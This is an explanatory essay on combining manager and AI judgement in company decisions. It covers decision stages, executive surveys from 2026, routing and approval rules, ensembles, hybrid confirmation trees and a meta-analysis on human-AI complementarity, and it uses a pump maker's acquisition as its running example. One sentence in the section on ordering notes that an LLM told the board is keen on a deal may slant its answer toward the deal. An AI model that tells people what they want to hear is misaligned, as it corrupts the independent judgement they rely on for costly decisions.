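# Combining human and AI judgement in company decisions: structures, explanations and checks against context

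## What is a hybrid human-AI decision, and what makes a decision strategic?

In a hybrid decision, a person and an AI system each contribute a judgement. A loan officer makes one when they check a computed credit score before granting or refusing a loan, and a board makes one when it asks a chatbot for the case against a merger before voting. Banks and retailers have used statistical models in this way for decades. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from text and answer in text. People now also use them for questions for which nobody had built a dedicated model, such as whether to enter a market or buy a company.

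People and AI systems can divide the work in several ways. The system may filter the options before anyone sees them, or the two may judge separately and a rule may combine their answers. The authority to settle the question is called the decision right. A manager or committee usually holds it, though firms give it to the system for some routine matters. When a manager departs from the system's recommendation, this is called an override. Following AI advice when it is wrong is over-reliance, and rejecting it when it is right is under-reliance.

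A strategic decision is a rare, hard-to-reverse choice that commits much of a firm's resources and whose outcome comes late. For example, a maker of industrial pumps with annual sales of €400 million might consider buying a smaller competitor for €120 million. Its managers give an AI system the competitor's published accounts, some market reports and their own sales figures, and the system recommends the purchase. But last month a buyer at the competitor's largest customer told the sales director that he planned to change supplier. This is private information, meaning a relevant fact that a manager knows but nobody gave to the system.

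The board would want to know what drove the recommendation, perhaps a forecast of market growth or an assumption about cost savings. Explainability is the degree to which people can find that out. The board would also want to know whether the reasoning fits the two companies, since savings typical of the industry may not exist if their factories make quite different pumps. Contextual validation means testing whether a recommendation holds for this firm, at this time and for this purpose, before acting on it. If the purchase goes badly, someone has to answer for it to the owners, the staff and possibly a court. This accountability depends on a decision record, which stores what people asked the AI, what it answered, what they judged themselves, who decided and why.

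### The stages of a decision

Much of what settles the purchase happens before the board says yes or no. One can split a decision into framing the question, finding options, predicting what each option would lead to, weighing those outcomes, choosing, and reviewing the result. Real decisions can return to earlier steps, as when people look for new options after a bad forecast, but the split is useful because AI systems contribute much more to some steps than to others. It also helps to distinguish LLMs from predictive models, which are statistical systems that learn from past cases how known facts relate to a later outcome.

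At the framing stage, the choice of question limits the options a company considers. If managers ask "How do we get into water-treatment pumps?" instead of "Should we buy this competitor?", they can also consider a licence, a joint venture, a new product line or hiring a team of engineers from elsewhere. A predictive model can't help at this stage, because someone must decide what it should predict before anyone can build it. An LLM can suggest other ways to frame the question if a manager asks for them, but if the manager enters only the question about buying the competitor, it will probably answer only that.

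Predictive models and LLMs can both help to find options. If the firm has data on past acquisitions that worked out, a predictive model can score several hundred pump makers by how closely they resemble them. An LLM can list candidates and alternatives from a description of the aim, and it can read annual reports faster than an analyst.

Predictive models are suited to forecasting, but they need comparable cases with recorded outcomes. If the pump maker has raised prices a dozen times, for example, a model can estimate from those episodes how many of the competitor's customers would leave after another rise. An LLM will produce a forecast in words or figures even without such cases or outcomes, so a reader may not be able to tell whether a figure is based on a dozen episodes or none.

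Weighing means deciding how much each of the aims held within a firm should count. The finance director cares about return on capital, the founding family fears debt, and the chief executive would like to run a bigger company. Software can calculate the best option once somebody has set the weight of each aim, and an LLM can write out each party's case, perhaps better than the party would. Neither can settle whose aim should prevail, because that depends on who has authority among the people who own and run the firm.

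Whoever holds the decision right then chooses. Many companies seem not to have worked out how AI affects that right. Associations Now's *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?* cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which 64 per cent of leaders recognised that AI's implications for decision-making matter, and 5 per cent reported great progress in dealing with them. Reviewing comes last and is easy to skip. Someone compares the outcome with the forecasts; engineers can retrain a predictive model on the difference, and an LLM can help reconstruct from the files what people believed at the time.

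An opinion article in Gulf News divides AI's role more coarsely, into organising evidence, suggesting options and recommending a course of action, and argues that each calls for a different level of scrutiny. That seems right. The distinction also matters when reading about the subject, because "we used AI for the decision" could refer to any of the six stages. In a survey, a chief executive who had an LLM summarise the competitor's accounts and one who asked it whether to bid would both report using AI.

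### Why strategic decisions differ from repeated ones

A shop that decides every evening how much milk to order has thousands of earlier evenings to learn from, and by the next night it knows whether it ran out or threw milk away. The till data contain nearly everything relevant to the decision. The dairy does not change its behaviour because of one order, and everyone in the shop agrees that waste and empty shelves are both bad. A predictive model does well under these conditions, and a manager who overrules it soon finds out whether the override was right.

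The pump maker has none of this. It may have bought two companies before, when interest rates were different. It could look at acquisitions by other firms, but it would have to judge which of them resemble its own case, so its answer would depend largely on that judgement instead of on the data.

The outcome takes years to arrive and is then hard to interpret. If profits have risen by the fifth year, the purchase may be the reason, or the whole industry may have boomed. Nobody can observe how the firm would have fared without the purchase. The firm learns even less from deals its board turned down, since it never finds out what they would have brought.

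Some of the decisive facts exist only inside the firm, often only in people's heads, like the sales director's conversation. Managers can type such facts into a prompt, but they first have to realise that the facts matter, and they will not want to write some of them down.

Rivals also react. One may make a higher bid, or go after both firms' customers while their managers are busy with the merger. A model fitted to past data describes the market before the bid. And the goals are in dispute, as they were between the finance director, the family and the chief executive, so the board might not agree on which outcome was good even with perfect foresight.

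These are differences of degree. A private equity fund that buys twenty companies a year comes closer to having a track record than the pump maker does, and approving a large business loan falls between the milk and merger examples. Strategic decisions also contain smaller questions that recur, such as how many customers will leave after a price rise. A firm can give that question to a predictive model and leave the larger decision to the board.

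Companies appear to draw a similar line in practice. In the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), a survey of 2,000 chief executives, respondents estimated that AI already makes 25 per cent of operational decisions without human intervention. The examples are price updates, stock allocation, the rerouting of shipments and automatic repair of IT incidents, all decisions whose rules can be written down in advance. The respondents expect the share to reach 48 per cent by 2030. That forecast warrants some caution, because nearly half of chief executives in IBM's 2024 survey expected advanced AI to be mainly driving growth by 2026, and in 2026 10 per cent said that it was. Between the two surveys, however, IBM changed its definition of advanced AI from generative systems to agentic ones, which carry out several steps on their own.

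The difference between the two kinds of decision also shapes what researchers can find out. To measure whether people decide better with AI, an experimenter needs a right answer to mark against and a large number of decisions. Suppose that managers choose well 60 per cent of the time alone and 70 per cent of the time with AI, which would be a large improvement. With the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the number of decisions required under each condition is about

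$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times 0.4+0.7\times 0.3)}{(0.7-0.6)^2} \approx 353$$

or some 700 in all. A supermarket chain passes that number in a morning. No company makes 700 acquisitions, and if one did, it would wait years for the marks.

Most experiments on human-AI decisions study repeated tasks with a known right answer, such as reading a medical scan or predicting whether a borrower will default. Their results apply to strategic decisions only by analogy. How people treat advice, such as whether they check it when they are in a hurry, may well carry over from loans to mergers. The accuracy gained by combining human and AI judgement is less likely to carry over, because it depends on how good the model is, and the model is good at loans because it was trained on so many of them.

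### How far executives use AI for decisions in 2026

Survey figures on executive use differ widely, and much of the difference comes from who answered and what exactly the sponsor asked.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) has the soundest sample. It surveyed almost 6,000 finance chiefs, chief executives and other executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, using stratified samples, which are designed so that the mix of firms resembles the mix in the economy. More than two-thirds of the top executives regularly used AI, and a quarter did not use it at all. Average use was 1.5 hours a week, but that covers all uses of AI, and help with decisions can only be part of it. The paper first circulated in February 2026, so use may have grown since.

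Confluent, a company that sells software for streaming live data between business systems, surveyed 200 British chief executives, founders and other top managers. According to Confluent's *Quick Thinking 2.0*, 62 per cent of them "use AI to make their decisions". According to ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI*, the same 62 per cent use it for most of their decisions, which is a much stronger claim. Associations Now quotes the stronger wording from Confluent's report, along with a further 18 per cent who do not use AI at all. The stronger wording is probably closer to the question people answered, because if the 62 per cent were everyone who uses AI for decisions, a fifth of the sample would be unaccounted for.

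Even so, it is hard to see how most British business leaders could make most of their decisions with AI when a far better sample, which includes Britain, averages 18 minutes of AI use a day. Confluent's respondents may have counted any decision they had consulted a chatbot before making, or they may have been unusually keen on AI. With 200 people, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way even if Confluent had picked them at random. Confluent also has a stake in the answers because it sells real-time data, and ITPro reports that 91 per cent of respondents said they would trust AI more if it ran on such data. A less often quoted finding is that 59 per cent still frequently rely on gut instinct.

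From February to April 2026, IBM, which sells AI systems and consulting, worked with the research firm Oxford Economics to survey chief executives and equivalent leaders in 33 countries and regions, and asked them directly about strategic decisions. Its press release words the main result in two ways (IBM, 2026). In the body, 64 per cent are comfortable "making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input"; in the summary at the top, nearly two-thirds are comfortable using AI "to help inform" such decisions. Someone who reads an AI-written market summary before a board meeting fits the second description but arguably not the first. Leaders who are comfortable with either practice may also not engage in it. The IBM Institute for Business Value presents the 64 per cent as a change of mind since 2025, when 62 per cent called generative AI too risky for their core business functions,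 but the two figures come from different questions and so do not show a trend.

In August 2026, Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers at companies with at least 100 employees. All of them already used AI at work, so the results do not describe executives in general. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8 per cent of the 503 executives surveyed trust AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3 per cent of workers without managerial duties. The figure for managers below executive level was 34.8 per cent, too close to the executives' figure to count as a difference. Peck cautions that the survey recorded stated trust and did not observe whether executives follow AI advice when much depends on it.

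*Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that, in the same survey, 81 per cent of executives said they always or usually check the facts in AI output before using it, compared with 71 per cent of workers. Yet executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output that they doubted. Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, attributes this to executives having less fear of losing their jobs over a mistake, which is a reasonable guess. If the answers are honest, checking does not always prevent people from using doubtful output, so a company that relies on its executives' diligence as the safeguard has reason to worry.

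A survey commissioned by the software company SAS looks at organisations instead of individuals. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that nearly 90 per cent of the 2,700 decision-makers surveyed said AI agents play some role in decisions where they work, while 66 per cent said they trust such agents. "Some role" includes even minor, routine decisions, such as when to reorder printer paper.

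None of these numbers measures whether the decisions were good. The closest evidence comes from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a survey of 1,719 people at all levels of seniority that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June. The sample spans 97 nations, with answers weighted by each nation's share of world output, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Half of those who use AI in their own jobs said that it helps them to make better decisions. This was one item on a list of possible experiences, and McKinsey offered no standard for "better". In the same survey, 37 per cent attributed any effect on their company's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier.

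Both figures can be true, because better decisions can take years to affect profit, and profit also depends on many other things. But a person's sense of having decided better is weak evidence of whether they did, particularly for strategic decisions, where the outcome that could correct that impression may be years away.

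## How can human and AI judgements be combined?

Whether AI improves a decision depends partly on who judges first, who sees whose answer and what happens when the person and the system disagree. Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh (2019), in *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the arrangements into three groups. Under full delegation, the AI system decides and nobody reviews the individual case. In a sequential structure, one party filters or proposes options and the other makes the final decision. Either can go first, so a model might cut 300 pump makers down to ten for managers to choose from, or managers might name ten and let a model choose. In an aggregated structure, a person and a system judge the same question, and a rule such as a vote or an average combines their answers.

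Shrestha and colleagues compare human and AI decisions on five factors: how precisely one can specify the space of options to search, how well people can interpret the process and its outcome, how many alternatives there are, how fast the decision must come, and whether the same inputs always produce the same decision (replicability).

Each factor favours some structures over others. A precisely specified search space suits delegation to AI, because engineers can write the aim and the permitted options into the system. When managers cannot yet say what counts as an option, people have to narrow the question before passing it to the AI. If someone will have to explain the decision to owners or a court, a person should make the final decision, or at least give a separate judgement. A long list of alternatives favours having an AI filter it first, whereas a person and an AI can each judge every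 option on a list of four. The need for speed favours delegation, since any structure that includes a person is as slow as that person. A fraud check on a card payment, for example, has to finish while the customer is standing at the till. The need for replicability also favours delegation, or a fixed rule for combining answers, wherever a firm wants to treat like cases alike. LLMs are less suitable for this because they can give different answers to the same question on different days.

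Most of this is a reason not to delegate the decision on the pump maker's €120 million purchase to AI. The options are few and vague, and the board has weeks to decide and will have to explain its decision. *Is Strategic Decision-Making Still Human?* (Okeke and Abel, 2026), a review of 62 publications that has not itself been peer reviewed, adapts the classification to strategic decisions. It keeps the sequential and aggregated structures but replaces full delegation with a structure in which people dominate.

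### Passing a case to whoever is more likely to be right

In the structures described so far, every case follows the same steps. A firm can also let an AI system decide the cases it handles well and pass the rest to a person. On some social media platforms, for example, an algorithm removes plainly inappropriate content and human moderators review everything else. Computer scientists call the task of building such a system "learning to defer".

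An older approach has the model hand over a case whenever it is unsure. If asking a person costs a fixed amount $c$, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error, the model should answer only when it is at least $1-c$ confident. With $c = 0.2$, that means 80 per cent. But this takes no account of how good the person is. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the fewest errors result if the model passes a case on whenever

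$$\max_y P(Y=y\mid x)\;\le\;P(M=Y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ stands for the facts the model has about the case, $Y$ for the correct answer and $M$ for the expert's answer. The left side is the chance that the model's best guess is correct, and the right side is the chance that the expert is correct.

Suppose a lender's model has 85 per cent confidence in its decision on one loan application, and its loan officers get 92 per cent of such applications right, perhaps because they know the local firms. Under the older rule the model decides this case, while under the newer one an officer does. On another application the model's confidence is only 60 per cent, but the officers get 55 per cent of such cases right. Under the older rule an officer decides that one, and will probably do worse than the model. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) makes the same point about ambiguous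 cases, which are worth passing on only if the ambiguity favours the expert.

The routing rule also affects how engineers should build the model. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example with two groups of cases and an expert who judges the larger group perfectly. A simple model trained on all the cases fits neither group, because it has to compromise between them. If engineers train the model and the routing rule together, the larger group can go to the expert, and the model only has to fit the smaller one, which it can do well. A firm that picks whichever model scores best on its own may therefore choose the wrong one for working with the expert.

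The firm needs records of past cases, because the method learns from the facts of each case, the right answer and what the expert said. Experts also get better or worse over time, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the rule to allow for this.

Private information is a harder problem because the model has to estimate when the expert knows something important that is missing from the model's own data. A model that has only the published accounts would assess the pump maker's target the same way before and after the sales director's conversation with the customer's buyer.

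A company without such records can still sort its decisions by type in advance. MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR) distinguishes routine, consequential, exploratory and strategic decisions by how ambiguous they are and how much is at risk. It considers routine decisions suitable for automation. For example, the telecoms company One NZ uses an AI agent to turn marketers' requests into customer lists for campaigns, which has cut the time this takes by 60 per cent. Sorting by type is crude because it treats every acquisition alike, but a firm can do it with a written policy instead of thousands of marked answers.

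### When both must approve and when one is enough

If a manager and an AI system each judge whether to approve a project, the firm needs a rule for when the project goes ahead. The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed two such rules in the 1980s. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every evaluator approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough.

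Suppose that the manager and the AI each approve 80 per cent of good projects and 20 per cent of bad ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one does not change the chance of a mistake by the other. If both must approve, the firm accepts $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64$ per cent of the good projects and $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4$ per cent of the bad ones. If either may approve, the firm rejects a project only when both reject it, so it accepts $1 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 96$ per cent of the good projects and $1 - 0.8 \times 0.8 = 36$ per cent of the bad ones.

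The strict rule suits an irreversible acquisition, and the lenient rule suits a cheap pilot, such as trying to sell pumps in one new region for six months. In an invented example, 20 of 100 proposals are good. A good acquisition earns €30 million and a bad one loses €60 million, while a good pilot earns €1 million and a bad one loses €50,000.

| Approval rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Result for acquisitions | Result for pilots |
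|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 16 | 16 | −€480m | +€15.2m |
| Both must approve | 12.8 | 3.2 | +€192m | +€12.6m |
| One approval is enough | 19.2 | 28.8 | −€1,152m | +€17.8m |

With these error rates, switching from the strict rule to the lenient one raises the acceptance rates of good and bad projects by 32 percentage points each. The lenient rule is therefore better only when accepting every proposal unread would make money. Doing so would gain €16 million on the pilots but lose €4.2 billion on the acquisitions.

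The table leaves out the cost of a second review, which is tiny compared with the stakes of an acquisition. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), also by Sah and Stiglitz, weighs the gain from more evaluation against its cost, and covers committees that can require different levels of consensus. AI makes extra evaluations cheap, but asking one model five times does not produce five independent judgements.

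Either rule also changes how much risk a firm takes, even if its managers' attitudes to risk stay the same. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026) gives the example of two people who each have a 50 per cent chance of approving a project. If both must agree, the chance of approval falls to 25 per cent. In the paper's mathematical model, a firm that requires unanimity behaves roughly like whichever member likes a given project least, and a polyarchy behaves like whichever member likes it most. A board that gives an AI system a veto to avoid bad deals should therefore expect to do fewer good deals as well.

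### What the order changes

Under the strict rule, who goes first doesn't change the calculated result, but it does change the manager's workload. If the AI filters the 100 proposals first, the manager reads only the 32 that pass, 16 good and 16 bad. If the manager goes first, they read all 100. With 300 pump makers on the list, the main attraction of an AI filter is that the manager has less to read.

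The drawback is that the manager never sees the 68 proposals that the AI rejected, four of which were good. However carefully the manager chooses, those four are lost, and the firm will probably never learn what it missed. Okeke and Abel argue that whoever filters the options holds part of the power over the decision. That seems right, and a board with the formal right to decide may in practice only be choosing from someone else's shortlist. One check is to add a few randomly chosen rejects to the list, unmarked. If managers keep picking them, the filter is too strict or uses the wrong criteria.

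When managers list the options before a model ranks them, the ranking leaves out any option the managers didn't think of. For example, if they list ten familiar competitors, the model can only rank those ten.

The order also affects independence. A manager who has read the system's recommendation to buy will find it hard to ignore. Suppose the manager copies the AI's answer half the time and otherwise judges as before. Under the strict rule, the share of bad projects approved rises from 4 to 12 per cent, and the share of good ones from 64 to 72 per cent. The manager still approves 80 per cent of good projects and 20 per cent of bad ones, so nobody who looked only at those rates would notice that the firm had lost half the benefit of its second opinion. A shortlist has a similar effect even without a recommendation, because every name on it has already passed.

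It can happen in the other direction too. If a manager tells an LLM that the board is keen on the deal, its answer may also favour the deal.

A manager who never sees the AI's answer cannot learn from a good argument or catch a bad one. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise that other researchers have tried, in which people commit to an answer before they see the AI's and may then revise it. This would be easy to arrange for an acquisition, with each director writing down a view and a price before opening the system's report.

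### Judging separately and combining the answers

Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues (2023) go further in *Human-AI Ensembles*, arguing that the two judgements should be made separately and then combined. Most plans for joint work give people and machines different parts of a task, such as having a model screen CVs while a manager interviews. In an ensemble, the person and the model each do the whole task. Berger and colleagues trace this approach to Phanish Puranam, who proposed it in 2021 and also co-wrote the ensembles paper. It works for judgements, though it would not for physical goods, because two forecasts that err in opposite directions can average out to a good forecast.

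For numerical estimates there is an exact relationship:

$$\text{error of the average}=\text{average individual error}-\text{diversity}$$

Errors here are squared distances from the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance of the individual estimates from their mean. Suppose a manager expects a merger to save €12 million a year, an AI system expects €6 million, and the true figure is €10 million. The individual errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The mean estimate is €9 million, and each estimate is 3 away from it, so the diversity is 9. Subtracting the diversity from the average error gives the error of the mean estimate, which is 1, lower than either individual error. But if the manager had correctly estimated €10 million, the mean would have been €8 million, with an error of 4. The error of the mean is never larger than the average individual error, but it can be larger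 than the error of the best individual estimate.

According to Choudhary and colleagues, an ensemble of a person and an AI system is likely to beat an ensemble of people or of machines under two conditions. The AI must do better than chance using data that can be digitised, and the person must do better than chance using knowledge that cannot be given to the AI, such as how a candidate came across in an interview. Neither has to be particularly accurate, and the AI may be the weaker of the two. Choudhary and colleagues judge that recruitment meets both conditions. Forecasting sales of a new product fails the first because the AI has too little usable data, and dynamic pricing fails the second because people know nothing relevant that is not in the data.

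The person and the system should each answer before seeing the other's answer, and a third party should combine the two answers by a rule. At the pump maker, the sales director and the AI might each estimate how many of the target's customers would stay, and the finance director would average the two estimates. Using a third party seems wise because someone who both makes a forecast and decides its weight will probably give it too much.

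A firm that replaces one member of a team with an AI system should therefore not automatically replace the least accurate one. A less accurate person who makes different errors from the rest may be worth keeping, because someone whose errors duplicate a colleague's adds little to the average. If the team members' errors already differ a good deal, adding the AI is more likely to help than replacing someone with it. Because the people and the AI both answer every question, the firm can later compare their records to check whether the arrangement is working.

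This argument is theoretical, with no data of its own, and it leaves out generative AI, which produces text or images. The paper lists acquisitions among the decisions to which ensembles could apply, but later excludes those too rare and peculiar for a firm to collect much data on, along with choosing a chief executive or entering a new industry. An AI trained on so few cases would do no better than chance. Only evidence can settle whether an LLM can beat chance on acquisitions. The conditions are easier to meet for the smaller, recurring questions within a strategic decision.

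### Calling in a second person when the two disagree

Averaging works for estimates, but one person and one AI can deadlock on a yes-or-no question. Berger and colleagues resolve this with what they call a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system first decide independently. If they agree, the firm adopts their answer. If they disagree, a second person decides. Either way, at least one person has endorsed the outcome.

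Let $p$ be the chance that a person is right and $q$ the chance that the AI is right, and assume that both people are equally accurate and all errors independent. The tree reaches the right answer in three ways. The first person and the AI may both be right, with probability $pq$. The first person may be right and the AI wrong, with the second person siding with the first, which has probability $p(1-q)p$. Or the first person may be wrong and the AI right, with the second person siding with the AI, which has probability $(1-p)qp$. Together these give

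$$pq+p\,[\,p(1-q)+(1-p)q\,]$$

With $p = 0.70$ and $q = 0.75$, this comes to $0.525 + 0.70 \times 0.40 = 0.805$, or 80.5 per cent. The expression in square brackets is the chance of disagreement, here 40 per cent. Each disagreement requires a second person, so the tree takes 1.4 human judgements on average. A majority vote among three people, in which the third votes only if the first two differ, would be right 78.4 per cent of the time and take 2.42 judgements on average. The tree is therefore slightly more accurate and needs about 42 per cent fewer human judgements.

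The tree beats a majority vote of three people if the AI is more accurate than a single person, and does worse if the AI is less accurate. It departs from the AI's answer only when both people contradict the AI, so it beats the AI alone only if two people who agree are more reliable than the AI. When two people who are each right 70 per cent of the time agree, the odds that they are right are 49 to 9, or about 84.5 per cent. If the AI is more accurate than that, the people make the result worse. With such people, the tree therefore outperforms both the majority vote and the AI alone only when the AI's accuracy is between 70 and 84.5 per cent.

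A firm can also adjust how readily the AI approves projects. If the AI rejects everything, a project needs both people's approval and the tree becomes a two-person hierarchy. If it accepts everything, one person's approval is enough and the tree becomes a polyarchy. Between these extremes, if each person and the AI approve 80 per cent of good projects and 20 per cent of bad ones, as assumed earlier, the tree accepts 89.6 per cent of good projects and 10.4 per cent of bad ones, which is better than a single judge on both counts. For acquisitions, a firm would make the AI strict.

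Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets that contained answers from both people and machines.

| Task | Cases | People | Gain over three-person majority (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermatoscope | 100 | 157 | 10.4 |
| Skin cancer, other photographs | 100 | 145 | 8.5 |
| Spotting deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 |
| Predicting criminal rearrest | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 |
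| Geopolitical forecasts, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | 10.4 |
| Geopolitical forecasts, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | 4.5 |

The tree needed between 28 and 44 per cent fewer human judgements than the majority vote, and it was more accurate than a majority of 15 people in all six datasets. For the main comparison, the researchers set the AI's strictness to the level that made the tree most accurate. This would normally overstate the tree's advantage, but the differences held when they chose the setting on some cases and tested it on others.

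The AI alone, however, was more accurate than the tree in every dataset, even for rearrest, where the AI was a simple statistical model that used only a defendant's age and number of earlier offences. Part of the reason is that people tended to agree with one another, and with the AI, more than their accuracy alone would produce. Such agreement narrows the range of conditions in which the tree can beat both alternatives, and when both kinds of agreement are strong, no such conditions remain. In five of the six datasets, people agreed more with each other than with the AI, so the AI provided a better second opinion than another person would have. Rearrest was the exception, by a small margin, and it also had the smallest gain.

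On this evidence, accuracy is a reason to choose the tree over a group of people, but not over the AI alone. Berger and colleagues defend the tree by arguing that law, accountability and public trust often require a person to approve the decision. That is a fair defence for a hospital, and probably for a board, but choosing the tree for that reason may reduce accuracy somewhat.

None of the six datasets contains a corporate strategy decision. Geopolitical forecasting comes closest, since the events are varied and their causes obscure. But every question had a clear answer within a fairly short time, and the forecasters were recruited online and had no particular expertise. The AI in the ForecastBench data was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. A stronger model would make the tree more accurate, but it would also be more likely to outperform the tree on its own.

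The researchers also assembled their trees afterwards from answers that people had given separately, so nobody knew that they were breaking a tie. In a company, the second person might learn that the first was the chief executive and defer to them.

The pump maker could still follow the steps, with one director and the AI judging the purchase separately and a second director, who has seen neither answer, deciding if they differ. It could not calculate the accuracy, because nobody knows $p$ or $q$ for acquisitions, but disagreement would still be informative. In the worked example, the answer is right 87.5 per cent of the time when the first person and the AI agree, and 70 per cent of the time when the second person has to decide. With €120 million at stake, the board might reasonably pay for more investigation if the first director and the AI disagreed, before the second director decided.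 Agreement is less reassuring than those figures suggest if the director and the AI both relied on the competitor's published accounts, because an error in the accounts would mislead them both and the second director would not be consulted.

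## When does the combination beat the better of the two?

The hybrid confirmation tree beat groups of people but not the AI alone, so whether it counts as a success depends on the comparison. Researchers use two standards. Under the lenient one, a person with AI has to do better than the person alone, which they call human augmentation. Under the strict one, the pair has to do better than whichever of the two is better alone. This is complementarity, which some papers call human-AI synergy. In symbols, with $S$ for the score on some task:

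$$\text{augmentation: } S_{\text{pair}} > S_{\text{human}} \qquad\quad \text{complementarity: } S_{\text{pair}} > \max(S_{\text{human}},\,S_{\text{AI}})$$

A firm that checks only whether its staff do better with the AI than without it can adopt a process that is worse than the AI alone. Suppose a lender's officers judge 80 per cent of loan applications correctly. In a pilot they see a model's recommendation first and get 85 per cent right, so the lender adopts this process. But the model alone would have got 90 per cent right. The lender now makes 50 more mistakes per 1,000 applications than the model would alone, and it also pays the officers' salaries. The pilot's results would not show this, because nobody scored the model's own recommendations. Scoring them takes little work if the software has stored them, although the lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have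 repaid.

The lenient standard is still the right one where the law or the owners require a person to decide, because the company can't then rely on the AI alone. Most boards are probably in that position when they buy a company. The AI alone can often make the smaller forecasts that feed into the purchase, and for those the strict standard shows whether involving a person improves accuracy.

### What 106 experiments found

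Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They searched for work published between January 2020 and June 2023, found 5,126 papers and kept 74. These papers reported 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments tested several conditions or used several measures.

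The tasks ranged from classifying images to writing text, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common unit, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely participants' scores spread), with a correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of five points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

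The pairs scored −0.23 on average against the better of the two (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which would be a loss of 2.3 points on the test just described. They scored +0.64 against the person alone, so the average pair did better than the person but worse than the better of the two.

The pairs scored an average of +0.30 against the AI alone, with an interval that just includes zero, so their result against the better of the two does not mean that they did worse than AI. Beating the better of the two is harder because the baseline switches to the person whenever the person is better. A firm can use the better of the two only if it knows which one that is, and nobody knows this for acquisitions. Against the worse of the two, the pairs scored +1.14, so a firm that doesn't know which is better may have a good reason to combine them, as insurance against picking the wrong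 one.

The results also varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98 per cent of the variation in the strict comparison reflects real differences between experiments and conditions rather than chance. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the human and AI together beat the better of the two alone in 140 of 315 comparisons. Two features of the experiments explained some of the variation.

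| Comparisons | Number | Pair against the better party | Pair against the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |

The two figures in the last row share a baseline and differ only because they come from separate statistical models. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed only those 121 comparisons, both figures came to 0.39.

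In decision tasks, participants chose between options or gave a number, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text. With only 34 comparisons, the gain for creation tasks is not clearly different from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically clear. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines ideas, which people supply, with routine filling-in, which AI does at least as well as people. If this carries over to companies, an LLM may complement managers better when they draft alternatives to buying the pump maker's competitor than when they vote on the purchase.

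The other feature was whether the person or the AI did better alone. When the person was better, the pair usually outperformed both, and when the AI was better, the pair usually did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, which used the same design, participant pool and AI accuracy for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and people who saw the AI's answer 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 81 per cent and people who saw the AI's answer 90 per cent.

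A person who departs from the AI's answer can repair an error or spoil a correct answer. Per hundred answers, participants spoiled four more than they repaired with the hotel reviews, but repaired 17 more than they spoiled with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong, which is a plausible guess, but one made after seeing the results.

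### Objections from the referees, and other limits

According to the referees' reports and replies in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the first manuscript of the meta-analysis covered only 25 papers. It also included new experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3, an early LLM. One referee doubted that such narrow evidence would generalise. Vaccaro and colleagues dropped their own experiments and extended the review to 74 papers.

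The manuscript used "weak synergy" to mean a human-AI pair doing better than the person alone. Another referee pointed out that by this definition people have synergy with Google and PowerPoint, and the published version uses "human augmentation" instead. The referee's point also applies outside the journal. A vendor who reports that managers decide better with its product has shown only that the product is a useful tool.

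A third referee argued that average performance is the wrong measure when the stakes are high. Hospitals and courts keep people involved because they fear rare, severe errors, and a person may catch these while making the average slightly worse. Suppose an AI system gets 95 of 100 investment decisions right, a person and the AI together get 93 right, and an ordinary error costs €10 million. If one of the AI's five errors costs €400 million and the pair would have avoided it, the AI's errors cost €440 million in total and the pair's cost €70 million.

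Vaccaro and colleagues accepted this and added a passage recommending measures that weigh errors by their cost. They could not apply such measures to the experiments they had, since many reported only overall accuracy. The objection therefore still holds, especially for acquisitions. But the referee did not show that people catch the disasters, and a confident chief executive may cause one that the AI would have avoided.

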